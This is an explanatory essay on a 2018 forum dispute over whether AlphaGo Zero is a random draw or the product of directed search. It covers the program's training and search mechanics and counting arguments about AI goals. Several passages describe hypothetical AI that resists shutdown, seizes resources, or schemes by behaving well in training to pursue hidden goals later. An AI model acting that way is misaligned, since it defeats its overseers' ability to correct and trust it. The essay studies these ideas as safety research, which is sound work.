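# Whether AlphaGo Zero is better modelled as a random draw from the good Go programs or as the product of optimised search

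## The dispute over AlphaGo Zero and what each side predicts

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In an early 2018 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant described it as a "random program" from the set of programs that play Go well, in reply to someone who had said it came from a search that was not random. They were using Go as an example in an argument about whether AI systems trained for one job will also gather resources, resist being switched off, or do other things that would help with almost any job. There seems to be little reason to expect such behaviour if a trained system is a random pick from everything that can do the job, but there may be more if it is the product of a powerful search.

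### The program and the thesis

The AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in 2017, having trained it entirely on games against itself, starting from random play and with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its two parts, a single neural network that evaluates positions and proposes moves, and a tree search that uses the network to look ahead. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against AlphaGo, the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi under the name AlphaZero. The forum participants use the two names interchangeably, and the difference matters little to their argument.

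A program here is any fixed procedure that takes a Go position and returns a move. A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each setting of the parameters gives a different program. Most settings produce nonsensical moves, but some play well. The programs that fit a particular design, such as one network layout, and also pass a test, such as playing Go well, form a *constrained program set*. AlphaGo Zero belongs to one such set, and the dispute is over what we can infer from its membership.

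Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same means useful. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable autonomous systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources. Bostrom refined this in 2012 into the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumentally useful goals. The standard illustration is a machine that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It predicts fewer paperclips if someone destroys it, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it doesn't value its existence for its own sake.

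Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a traveller who finds giant pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can guess that some intelligence built them without knowing what they are for, because builders with very different purposes would all need to move energy efficiently. A process that keeps choosing whatever leads to its goal will arrive at cables whenever they help, without any special drive towards them.

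Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the intuition into a small mathematical model in which the universe is divided into regions, each in some state, and an agent chooses an action in every region at every step. The resources it holds determine which actions are available. Its utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, is a sum over the regions, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), and the agent picks the feasible strategy whose final state scores highest. Extra resources can only widen its later choices, so they never hurt, and they help whenever the best strategy needs them. The agent will therefore take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. This applies even in a region whose state adds nothing to the score, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an agent's indifference to humans would not protect them.

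The argument is simple and, given the model, hard to resist, but it assumes an agent that already picks the best feasible strategy. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, states the thesis as two claims, that power would be useful to agents with many different aims and that *for that reason* they will seek it. One can accept the first and doubt the second, as the sceptic of 2018 did. Critics have also disputed individual items on the list of convergent means. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that goal preservation does not belong on the list, since an agent that drops a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it has.

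*Convergent behaviour* is the kind of behaviour the thesis predicts. For a game player, it can occur inside or outside the game. In-game convergent behaviour consists of moves that would serve many different plans. Convergent behaviour outside the game would involve the computer, the opponent or the operators, such as an attempt to obtain more processors.

### The exchange

The discussion began with the post *Against Instrumental Convergence* (2018), which grants that convergence follows for nearly all utility maximisers but denies that most possible minds are utility maximisers in the relevant sense. A familiar objection cites a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising some utility function. The author replies that a function obtained in this way merely encodes the agent's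 decision procedure and is no less complex than the agent itself, so no simple conclusion follows from its existence. This is a good answer, and the commenter who later brought up AlphaGo Zero agreed.

The rest of the post depends on a claim about the "mindspace", the collection of all possible algorithms, perhaps narrowed to those that meet some definition of intelligence. The author holds that most of its members lack any property that nobody selected for. If people search it for minds that can run a paperclip factory, they will find minds that run the factory well enough to pass the test and no better. The collection includes a mind that goes on to cover the universe in paperclips, but it also includes one that does the work and then shuts down or sits in an empty loop. The author concludes that random searches of the mindspace are relatively safe, even when they turn up minds that are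 not well aligned with human wishes.

The post admits that it is a rationalisation of its author's lack of alarm, and that nobody has verified its claims about what the mindspace contains. It also concedes that utility maximisers, though uncommon, might be the smallest minds that pass the tests, in which case a semi-random search would find them out of proportion to their numbers. Counting programs is therefore not enough, because one also needs to know how likely the search is to land on each.

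The factory example also fits AlphaGo Zero badly in one respect, because a factory test has a fixed pass mark. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself, so the standard rose as it improved, and play that only just met the standard soon fell below it.

The commenter argued that convergent goals are simply things that help with a large class of problems, and that the most general methods that beat random search work by using them. AlphaGo Zero "was not a (uniformish) random search on Go programs", the commenter wrote, and humans were not a random search on creatures either. ("Uniformish" means that every candidate has roughly the same chance of being chosen.) The commenter concluded that the post should not make anyone less worried about AI.

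The author accepted that neither search was uniform but still classed both results as random programs. Now calling the program AlphaZero, the author described it as a random member of the set of programs that are good at Go and satisfy "some structure set by the creators", and argued that the search had not been intentional enough to make a difference. The author also argued that nothing in training rewarded convergent behaviour, so the trained player most likely has none. For example, a variant that tried to obtain more computing power would gain no advantage in its games.

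The second argument is different from the first, and better, because it doesn't assume that AlphaGo Zero is a typical member of any group. Someone could think "random" is the wrong word for a system that took so much directed training and still agree that training does not push it towards behaviour that never affects the result of a game.

The commenter then gave some ground and admitted to having been confused when writing the earlier remark. The thought behind it was that the processes that wrote AlphaGo Zero and humans are very non-random, even if they use random numbers, and that *those processes* use convergent means, such as stored resources, intelligence and hard drives in safe locations. The author could then hold that convergence may guide the construction of an agent without giving any reason to expect it in the agent. The commenter believed that this was "not true in general" but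 said that a defence would take more words, and so gave no argument for the claim that would have most damaged the post, that strongly directed searches tend to produce agents with convergent tendencies of their own.

The post's author had made the same distinction in another branch of the thread. A commenter whom others call habryka had objected there that real AI systems are not random picks, because people choose designs that use reward functions to achieve things. The author answered that an AI that does something differs from an AI that has the goal of doing it. Developers use a cost function to build a neural network, but the finished network does not contain one. The training program does have such a function and shows convergence, but the agent it produces usually doesn't show convergence unless training included situations that rewarded the behaviour. Another participant pointed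 out that nobody can guarantee that training won't include such situations.

The later post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* generalises this point, arguing that claims about the goals of AI systems should specify whether they apply during training or after deployment. It restates the convergence thesis as a claim about training, namely that a wide range of training environments will lead to goal-directed behaviour aimed at the familiar convergent goals. This is roughly what the commenter needed to show, and a theorem about ideal maximisers cannot establish it because it is a claim about what training does.

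### Three things called search

Part of the trouble in 2018 was that "search" can refer to three different processes in a system like AlphaGo Zero.

Training is a search over parameters that starts from a network that plays at random and produces a program that plays superbly. Both sides of the AlphaGo Zero exchange had this search in mind. The commenter described a search "on Go programs", and the post's author described searches in the mindspace. In the partial concession, the commenter widened "search" to include everything that went into building AlphaGo Zero, including people and hardware, which is why the hard drives were mentioned.

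DeepMind's engineers designed the tree search, which searches over moves and outputs one, both in training and in play. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising lines of play from the current position. Neither side mentioned the tree search when discussing AlphaGo Zero. This is surprising because it is the one part of the system that undoubtedly plans, and it was not drawn at random. In the author's own terms, it belongs to the structure that the creators set.

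A third kind of search would be planning that the network learned to do without an engineer writing it. The network might represent future moves and use them to choose the present one, which is called learned look-ahead. One participant was thinking of something similar when arguing that convergence applies to anything that does "backchaining", which means reasoning backwards from a wanted outcome to the steps that lead to it. This participant thought backchaining was so useful that most competent mind-like programs probably do it somewhere.

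The author's counterexample was a chess program that imagines winning and looks for ways to get there. Convergence implies that it would resist being turned off or drug its opponent, but if it plans only over chess moves, it will never come across those options. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues similarly against Omohundro, who had described chess programs as potentially dangerous. It says that people define a chess program's search space to be the game of chess. Another commenter on LessWrong suggested that believers in convergence could accept all this. They would expect a planning chess program to show convergence *within chess*, by often carrying out sub-plans that serve many other chess plans. On this view, unsafe programs would differ in that their plans are about the natural world.

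The author was not satisfied. Bostrom describes a machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and he would presumably expect the same of a chess program. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit a version of the example to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.) The problem would also not be very interesting if confining a program to chess were enough to solve it.

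The suggestion about chess plans still looks correct for a hand-written tree search. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent seizes resources because seizing them is among its feasible actions, whereas a tree whose branches are legal moves doesn't include seizing the power supply. The Riemann machine is dangerous because its plans can include actions in the physical world. Learned planning is less clear-cut because no engineer specified what it can consider, although AlphaGo Zero's network takes only the positions of the stones as input.

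### The predictions side by side

The thread contains two general positions. On the *random-draw view*, a trained system is a typical member of its constrained set of programs, so it should lack properties that nobody selected for. On the *directed-optimisation view*, a trained system is best understood as the product of a strong, non-random search, and it should have the features that make such searches succeed. No participant gave a full set of predictions, so parts of the table extend what they said.

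| | Random-draw view | Directed-optimisation view |
|---|---|---|
| In-game convergent behaviour | Present where it helps to win, because the test selects for winning | Present and common, because moves that serve many plans help any strong player |
| Convergent behaviour outside the game | Absent, unless training happened to reward it | In the strong form, a real possibility in trained agents generally; in the form that survived the partial concession, expected of the building process but not necessarily of the player |
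| Properties nobody selected for | Any given one is probably missing | Some are likely, namely those that make for success across many problems |

The first row hardly separates the views, because a Go program that often makes broadly useful moves would surprise neither side. In the second row, the views differ only if the directed-optimisation view takes its strong form, which the commenter did not defend. The random-draw view predicts that AlphaGo Zero never acts beyond the board, but anyone who thinks the system is a product of intense optimisation that was entirely about Go would predict the same.

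The remaining row, the third, depends largely on what "selected for" covers. DeepMind's training rewarded winning games. It did not directly reward recognising which groups of stones are safe from capture, but a program that could not do this in some form would lose. Read strictly, the post's claim that most minds lack every property nobody selected for is therefore false, because passing a hard test requires many abilities that are not directly rewarded. The claim presumably covers only properties that a program could lack and still pass. The two sides disagree about whether a general tendency to plan towards outcomes is one of those properties or comes with playing Go at this level.

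## How AlphaGo Zero is trained and how it chooses moves

Training runs AlphaGo Zero's neural network and its tree search in a loop. The search uses the network to find better moves than the network would pick by itself. The network then learns to pick those moves, which makes the next search stronger. Chance affects this loop in several places, but the loop also steadily pushes the network towards winning, so both sides in 2018 could cite a real feature of the training.

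### What the network computes

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids of ones and zeros, each the size of the 19×19 board. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last shows which colour is to play. The input includes earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating them, and the colour because White gets some points as compensation for moving second.

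From this input the network computes two outputs, p and v. p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how likely the current player is to win. In symbols, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ is the set of adjustable parameters. Between input and output, the network has layers of small filters that work the same way all over the board, a design DeepMind took from image recognition. The first version had 20 blocks of these layers and a later, stronger one had 40.

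A player could stop here and choose the move with the highest probability. DeepMind tested such a player, but AlphaGo Zero normally searches first.

### How the search chooses a move

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are legal moves. For each move a from a position s, it stores the number of visits N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) and the probability P(s, a) that the network gave the move. The tree grows through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and, in every position it reaches, follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

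U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum counts the visits to all the moves in s, and c_puct is a constant. Q is high for moves that have led to good positions so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Every bonus is zero until the first visit. After that, a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search tries others.

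When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position to the tree and uses its value to update the average value Q of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also judged positions by playing fast games to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped this step, so its search involves little randomness despite the name "Monte Carlo".

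Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c_puct is 1. The first five simulations might go as follows, with made-up values from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.4 |
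| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |

All the scores start at zero, and in this example the search breaks the tie by trying A, the network's first choice. A turns out to be slightly bad. Its bonus is now 0.30, half what it would be if A were still untried, so the second simulation follows B, which looks good. From the third simulation on, the search continues through B into the opponent's replies. These return slightly lower values than B's first one, but B stays ahead. In the sixth simulation the search would return to A, because A's bonus has grown enough to raise its score to 0.47, against 0.43 for B.

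In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. When τ = 1, each move's probability is proportional to its number of visits, so after five simulations in the example, the probabilities are 20% for A, 80% for B and 0% for C. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most visited move approaches 100%.

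### What the network learns from

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of each training game and searches before every move. For each position it records the search probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the win estimate. If the network gave v = 0.1 in the example position and the player won, the term is 0.81. The second term is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example, the network gave 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the search gave 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so the term is 1.07. A perfect match would give 0.50. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by c, here 0.0001. It discourages large parameters, which makes the network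 less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of 2,048 positions. The first version of AlphaGo Zero took 700,000 of these steps and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. The larger version took 3.1 million steps and played 29 million games in 40 days. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a blog analysis, estimates that self-play in the three-day run needed about 2,000 of Google's specialised chips working in parallel.

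*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes the whole loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy (a rule that gives a probability to each move in each position) and improving it. The search improves the policy because it can usually find stronger moves than the network. It applies the rules exactly, looks ahead, and averages over many positions, so that errors in single evaluations tend to cancel. In the example, the network's favourite move looked worse as soon as the search had played it. The second term of the loss then trains the network to imitate this stronger play, giving B straight away without any search.

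It is less obvious how this gets started, since a search has nothing useful to average when its evaluations are random. Modern Descartes suggests that real information enters only when a simulation reaches the end of a game and when the network learns from final results. The network would first learn that having more stones on the board goes with winning. The search would then begin to steer towards captures, and the move probabilities would follow. This order is a guess, but it fits how the system works. Everything the system learns about good play ultimately comes from the rules and the scores of finished games.

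DeepMind used Elo ratings to measure how much of AlphaGo Zero's final strength came from the search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. By the usual formula, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full system. But the network alone was rated close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015 using its own tree search. The network had therefore learned to play very well without the search, though these ratings don't show whether it does some looking ahead internally.

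*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. It found that planning was most useful during learning, for generating games and computing the training targets, across tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. The 2,130-point Elo gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search suggests that, in full-size Go, search also matters a lot during play.

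### When the improvement is guaranteed

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that each round of training improves the system slightly. That fairly describes how the training went, but the method doesn't guarantee that every round helps.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) defines a search as improving on the network if the expected value of the move it chooses is at least the average value of the network's own play. That average is Σ π(a)q(a), where π(a) is the probability that the network plays move a and q(a) is the move's true value. The paper gives a simple case in which a plausible search fails to improve on the network. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its play is worth 0.2 on average. A search that checks only the two most probable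 moves never evaluates the third, so its choice is worth 0.

AlphaZero's search, which is nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's, can go wrong in a similar way when it runs few simulations, because it may not visit every move at the root. Move C in the example above got no visits. If C had been a winning move, the training target would still have pushed the network's probability for it towards zero. DeepMind adds random noise at the root, which makes the search more likely to visit such moves, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise also breaks the guarantee, since it can make an already optimal policy worse.

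With many simulations the picture is better. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem, namely to find the probabilities y that maximise

q · y − λ_N · KL(π_θ, y)

Here q · y is the average of the search's value estimates for the moves, weighted by y, and the KL term measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities π_θ. The weight on that term is λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves. With three moves and c = 1, it falls from 0.28 after five simulations to 0.04 after 500. A longer search therefore relies less on the network's probabilities and more on the values it has found. DeepMind's engineers wrote the selection rule by hand, without this optimisation problem in mind.

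The approximation is poor when simulations are few. A newly discovered good move needs many visits before the counts reflect its value, the counts allow only coarse fractions, and moves that are never visited get no improvement. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a small version of MuZero and tested it on the Atari game Ms Pacman. The exact version did far better with five simulations per move, but only marginally better with 50.

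Danihelka and colleagues went further and designed a search that provably improves on the network's policy. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability, keeps the moves with the highest totals and evaluates them. Without the evaluations, picking the highest total would be the same as drawing a move at random from the policy. The search adds a term that rises with a move's value before it picks the highest total, so it can only replace the drawn move with one that is at least as good. This holds for every draw of the random numbers, even with two simulations, provided that the values are correct. On a 9×9 board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the new version learned reliably with two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, notes that a provable improvement of this kind is unusual among variants of MCTS, which are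 often used mainly as heuristics.

AlphaGo Zero had no such proof, but it ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move from at most 362 options, and Danihelka and colleagues agree that the older search works well when simulations are plentiful. Their own guarantee also depends on correct values, but in practice the values come from a network that is still learning. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* reports that systems of this type may stop improving on single-player tasks when the network can't predict outcomes well enough. Training can therefore be strongly directed and still fail to improve the program, or even make it worse, if the value estimates guiding it are bad.

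### The replacement gate

DeepMind added a safeguard against this. After every 1,000 training steps, the software saved a copy of the network and played it against the best network so far for 400 games, with a full search on both sides. The copy replaced the best network for generating training games only if it won more than 55% of these games.

According to Modern Descartes, two equally strong players would each win 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The 55% threshold, or 220 wins, is two standard deviations above that average, so a new network that was no better than the old one would pass about one time in forty.

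This gate is the part of training that most resembles the process described in *Against Instrumental Convergence*, in which people draw a program, test it and keep it if it passes. But the candidates were successive versions of one network that was being continuously adjusted. The gate decided only which version generated the games, and the gradient steps continued whether or not a candidate passed.

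AlphaZero has no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that SGD updates continually and whose latest version always generates the games. After 34 hours of training on Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, which shows that superhuman play doesn't require a step in which whole networks pass or fail a test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because AlphaZero also played far more training games (21 million), used larger batches and ran half as many simulations per move.

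### Where chance enters and what directs the process

The table sets the sources of chance in AlphaGo Zero's training beside whatever directs the same stage.

| Stage | Chance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random initial parameters | A network layout that engineers chose because it suits grids |
| Search during self-play | Random noise, with a weight of 25%, in the move probabilities at the root; a random rotation or reflection of each position before the network evaluates it | The selection rule, which returns to moves with high values |
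| Choice of move during self-play | For the first 30 moves of a game, a draw in proportion to visits (τ = 1) | The visit counts themselves; after move 30, the most visited move |
| Network updates | Random batches from the latest 500,000 games | Gradient steps towards the search's probabilities and the actual winner |
| Replacement of the best network | Luck in the 400 test games | The 55% threshold |
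| Search settings | Whatever luck affected the preliminary run | Automated tuning for the strongest self-play |

AlphaGo Zero resigned games that were clearly lost to save time, but it played 10% of games to the end to check that it wasn't resigning too early. The games, training and tests ran at the same time on many machines, so small differences in timing could presumably affect which games went into which batch.

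Most of the randomness is there to vary the games, because a network that always played its highest-rated move would keep producing the same few. Noise at the root ensures that the search may try any move, though it can still reject bad ones, and random sampling of opening moves produces a variety of positions to learn from. The directed steps then determine what the network learns from those positions. The initial parameters, by contrast, are an arbitrary starting point, and no later step is designed to remove their influence. They may affect which strong player training produces, but they hardly explain its strength.

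The search over Go programs was therefore not "uniformish" in the commenter's sense. The post's author accepted this and claimed only that the result was a random member of the set of good programs with the right structure. That claim could still be true, because a directed process could reach the set every time yet land in an arbitrary part of it.

### What people wrote and what training found

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* lists the knowledge of Go that people put into the system. The search has the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. The input has the shape of the board and always presents the position from the point of view of the player to move. The training procedure uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing of importance. AlphaGo Zero has no opening book, no advice on tactics, and no rule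 against filling in its own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive), which previous Go programs had.

People also designed the selection rule, the loss, the noise, the training schedule and the layout of the network, none of which is specific to Go. The layout made a measurable difference. DeepMind trained networks of four designs on the same self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the older type of layer with the newer one raised the rating by over 600 points. Using one network for both outputs, where AlphaGo Lee had used two, added about 600 more.

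Everything else is in the parameters. During training, AlphaGo Zero came to play standard corner sequences that human professionals use, and later preferred variations that were new to them. It learned to handle life and death, capturing races and the opening, but was surprisingly slow to master ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Its play also came to differ from that of humans. A network of the same design that DeepMind trained on human games predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

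The general method for looking ahead is in place before training begins, and training adds judgement about one particular game. Silver and colleagues used the same search, with largely the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

The random-draw view can therefore apply only to the parameters, because people wrote the tree search. Training also held the parameters to a more specific standard than playing Go well. Each step pushed the network towards the tree search's move choices and towards correct predictions of the winner. The set of all networks that play Go well is larger than the set this training aims at, so how typical AlphaGo Zero is depends on which set it is compared with.

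## What a random draw from a constrained set of programs means

A program can be typical of a set only relative to some rule that gives each member a probability. Another participant in the 2018 thread asked for the rule behind *Against Instrumental Convergence*, and its author described one. The rule starts with a length-based distribution over all programs, or perhaps over all neural networks, and removes those that fail some fairly simple test of their output, such as classifying a given set of cat pictures correctly. The remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and the draw is made from the resulting distribution.

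### The filtered draw

The usual length-based distribution gives a program p of ℓ(p) bits a prior probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves it. If C is the constrained program set, the filtered probability of a member is

P(p | C) = 2^(−ℓ(p)) / Σ_{q in C} 2^(−ℓ(q))

and programs outside C get zero. Suppose three programs pass the test, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights stand in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the draw picks them with probabilities of 73%, 18% and 9%. Equal weights are not an option here, because there are infinitely many programs and equal probabilities for all of them cannot add up to one.

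For a neural network with a fixed layout, the draw is over parameter settings θ:

P(θ | C) = P₀(θ) / ∫_C P₀(θ′) dθ′

P₀ could be the distribution that training draws its starting parameters from. Many parameter settings produce the same player, so a player's probability is the total probability of the settings that produce it. In principle, one could make this draw by trying random parameters until a network meets the constraint. The average number of attempts is one divided by the prior probability of meeting the constraint, which is far too many to be practical for Go.

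The two versions give very different results for Go. If the test has no time limit, a very short program can play perfectly by applying the rules and trying every continuation to the end of the game. It would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, but the length-based prior ignores running time. A length-weighted draw from the programs that play Go well would therefore probably produce an exhaustive planner, or something equally short and slow, and almost never AlphaGo Zero's network, which has millions of parameters. The post concedes that utility maximisers might be the smallest minds that pass a test, and this seems close to true for Go without a clock. The parameter version excludes the exhaustive planner, because a fixed layout also fixes how much the network can compute. It is the more sensible reading of the claim about AlphaGo Zero.

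### Filtering and climbing

Training starts with one network and adjusts it, rather than filtering random networks until one passes. The post addresses this difference by comparing machine learning to picking a random point on a world map, then finding the nearest point that is 2 km above sea level. The second step isn't random, but the post argues that the outcome still is, and that its distribution will "most likely be close" to what filtering would give.

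The result of a search can be far from a random draw. For example, suppose a row of 100 cells has ten that pass a test, one at cell 20 and the rest at cells 71 to 79. A random draw from the passing cells picks each with a probability of 10%. A search that starts at a random cell and climbs to the nearest passing one ends at cell 20 with a probability of 45%.

| Passing cells | Filtering | Climbing | Starting cells that lead there |
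|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the peak) | 10% | 45% | 1 to 45 |
| 71 (plateau edge) | 10% | 26% | 46 to 71 |
| 72 to 78 (plateau interior) | 70% | 7% | 72 to 78 |
| 79 (plateau edge) | 10% | 22% | 79 to 100 |

So many climbs end at the peak because there are no other passing cells nearby. Of the 55 climbs that end elsewhere, 48 stop at an edge of the plateau, and very few end in its interior, which holds most of the passing cells. Similarly, on the real map, Hawaii's volcanoes hold a tiny share of the world's land at 2 km, but they are the nearest such land for a large part of the Pacific.

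Whether this matters depends on the property. If someone paints some of the cells red without regard to position, red is on average equally likely under both procedures, and on a map with many passing points the two probabilities would usually be close. This is probably what the author had in mind. But a property related to how easy a point is to reach can be rare in the set and common among the results of a climb. Being isolated is one such property in the row of cells. In the space of networks, a general habit of planning might be another, or it might be unusually hard to reach, and we can't tell which from the definition of the set. Only experiments on real networks can show how closely the chance that training finds a solution matches that solution's share of the space.

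### What to count

The participant who asked for a distribution thought that nobody can say much about what a random program will probably do without one, because almost any such claim is true under some distribution. The author replied that the choice of distribution hardly matters, except for "some convoluted ones", and that "random" meant nearly anything not entirely intentional.

The choice matters even in a simple case. Suppose that each day a machine either gathers firewood or rests. It passes a test if it gathers on days one and two, and nobody checks day three. If we pick a machine at random from those that pass, how likely is it to gather on day three?

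| What we draw | What passes | Chance of gathering on day three |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, equally weighted | Gather every day; gather on days one and two only | 50% |
| Programs, weighted by length | "Always gather" (3 bits); "gather except on day three" (6 bits) | 89% |
| Parameters of a tiny network | All w and b for which w + b and 2w + b are above zero | 95% |
| Plans, equally weighted | Lists of three daily actions that bring in at least two loads | 75% |

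A function here is a table of what the machine does each day, and two tables pass. The program lengths are made up, but an exception normally takes extra bits. The tiny network gathers on day x if wx + b is above zero, with w and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The values of w and b that pass cover an area of 1.75, and those that also gather on day three cover 1.67 of it. Plans need a slightly different test, because someone carries out a plan once and judges it by its result. Of the four plans that bring in at least two loads, three include gathering on day three. If the target rises to three loads, the only plan that passes gathers every day.

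None of these distributions is convoluted, and the second is the author's own. The second also depends on the programming language. In a language with a short word for "gather twice and then rest", the two lengths could swap, and 89% would become 11%. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a theorem that moving from one universal machine (a machine that can run any program) to another changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. Someone predicting a long sequence of data will therefore make only a limited number of extra mistakes. The theorem helps little with a single draw, because changing each program's length by three bits is enough to turn odds of 8 to 1 into 1 to 8.

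*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the disc. The post concludes that "random" means nothing until we know something about the sampling process.

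The sampling process for AlphaGo Zero is the training procedure that DeepMind published, run with fresh random numbers each time. In this sense, every trained network is a random draw from the networks that training might have produced. But this is true of the output of any process involving chance, and we can't predict anything from it. The random-draw view is informative only if the networks that training produces are distributed much like some set we can describe without referring to the training, such as the networks that would pass a filter.

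### Counting arguments in both directions

According to the 2018 post, most programs that pass a test lack convergent goals, so a search will probably find one that lacks them. Others have used arguments of the same form to reach alarming conclusions. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applied one to "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. He argues that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well in training. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select one. Belrose and Pope (2024) quote and attack this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Carlsmith finds a looser version more compelling, though he concedes that it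 is "not especially principled". It holds only that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

The post and Carlsmith disagree partly because they count different things. The post counts all the programs that pass and expects few of them to have far-reaching goals, while Carlsmith counts the goals that a system might have, given that it has some. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* extends Carlsmith's approach. It argues that a system capable enough to realise that it is in training will earn high reward whatever it ultimately wants, to avoid being changed. Training then does not determine the goal, which ends up arbitrary, perhaps with a bias towards goals that are short to describe.

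A program may well lack an optional feature that nobody selected for. But if a program must have some setting and nobody selects it, the setting will be arbitrary. In the post, goals are optional features, while in the later argument they are settings that a program must have. There is little basis for applying the second view to AlphaGo Zero, because its network's only inputs are the stones and whose turn it is, and it cannot detect that it is in training.

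Belrose and Pope reply to Carlsmith with a parody in which a network learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10 to the power of 430 million possible functions from pairs to sums. Training on 992 examples rules out nearly all of these functions, but about 10 to the power of 430 million still remain, and almost all of them give wrong answers outside the examples. A function drawn uniformly from those that remain would get about 5,000 of the other 100 million sums right, by luck. Real networks trained on this problem do learn to add pairs they have never seen. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that fit their examples and fail on everything else, so an inability to represent the bad functions doesn't explain this success.

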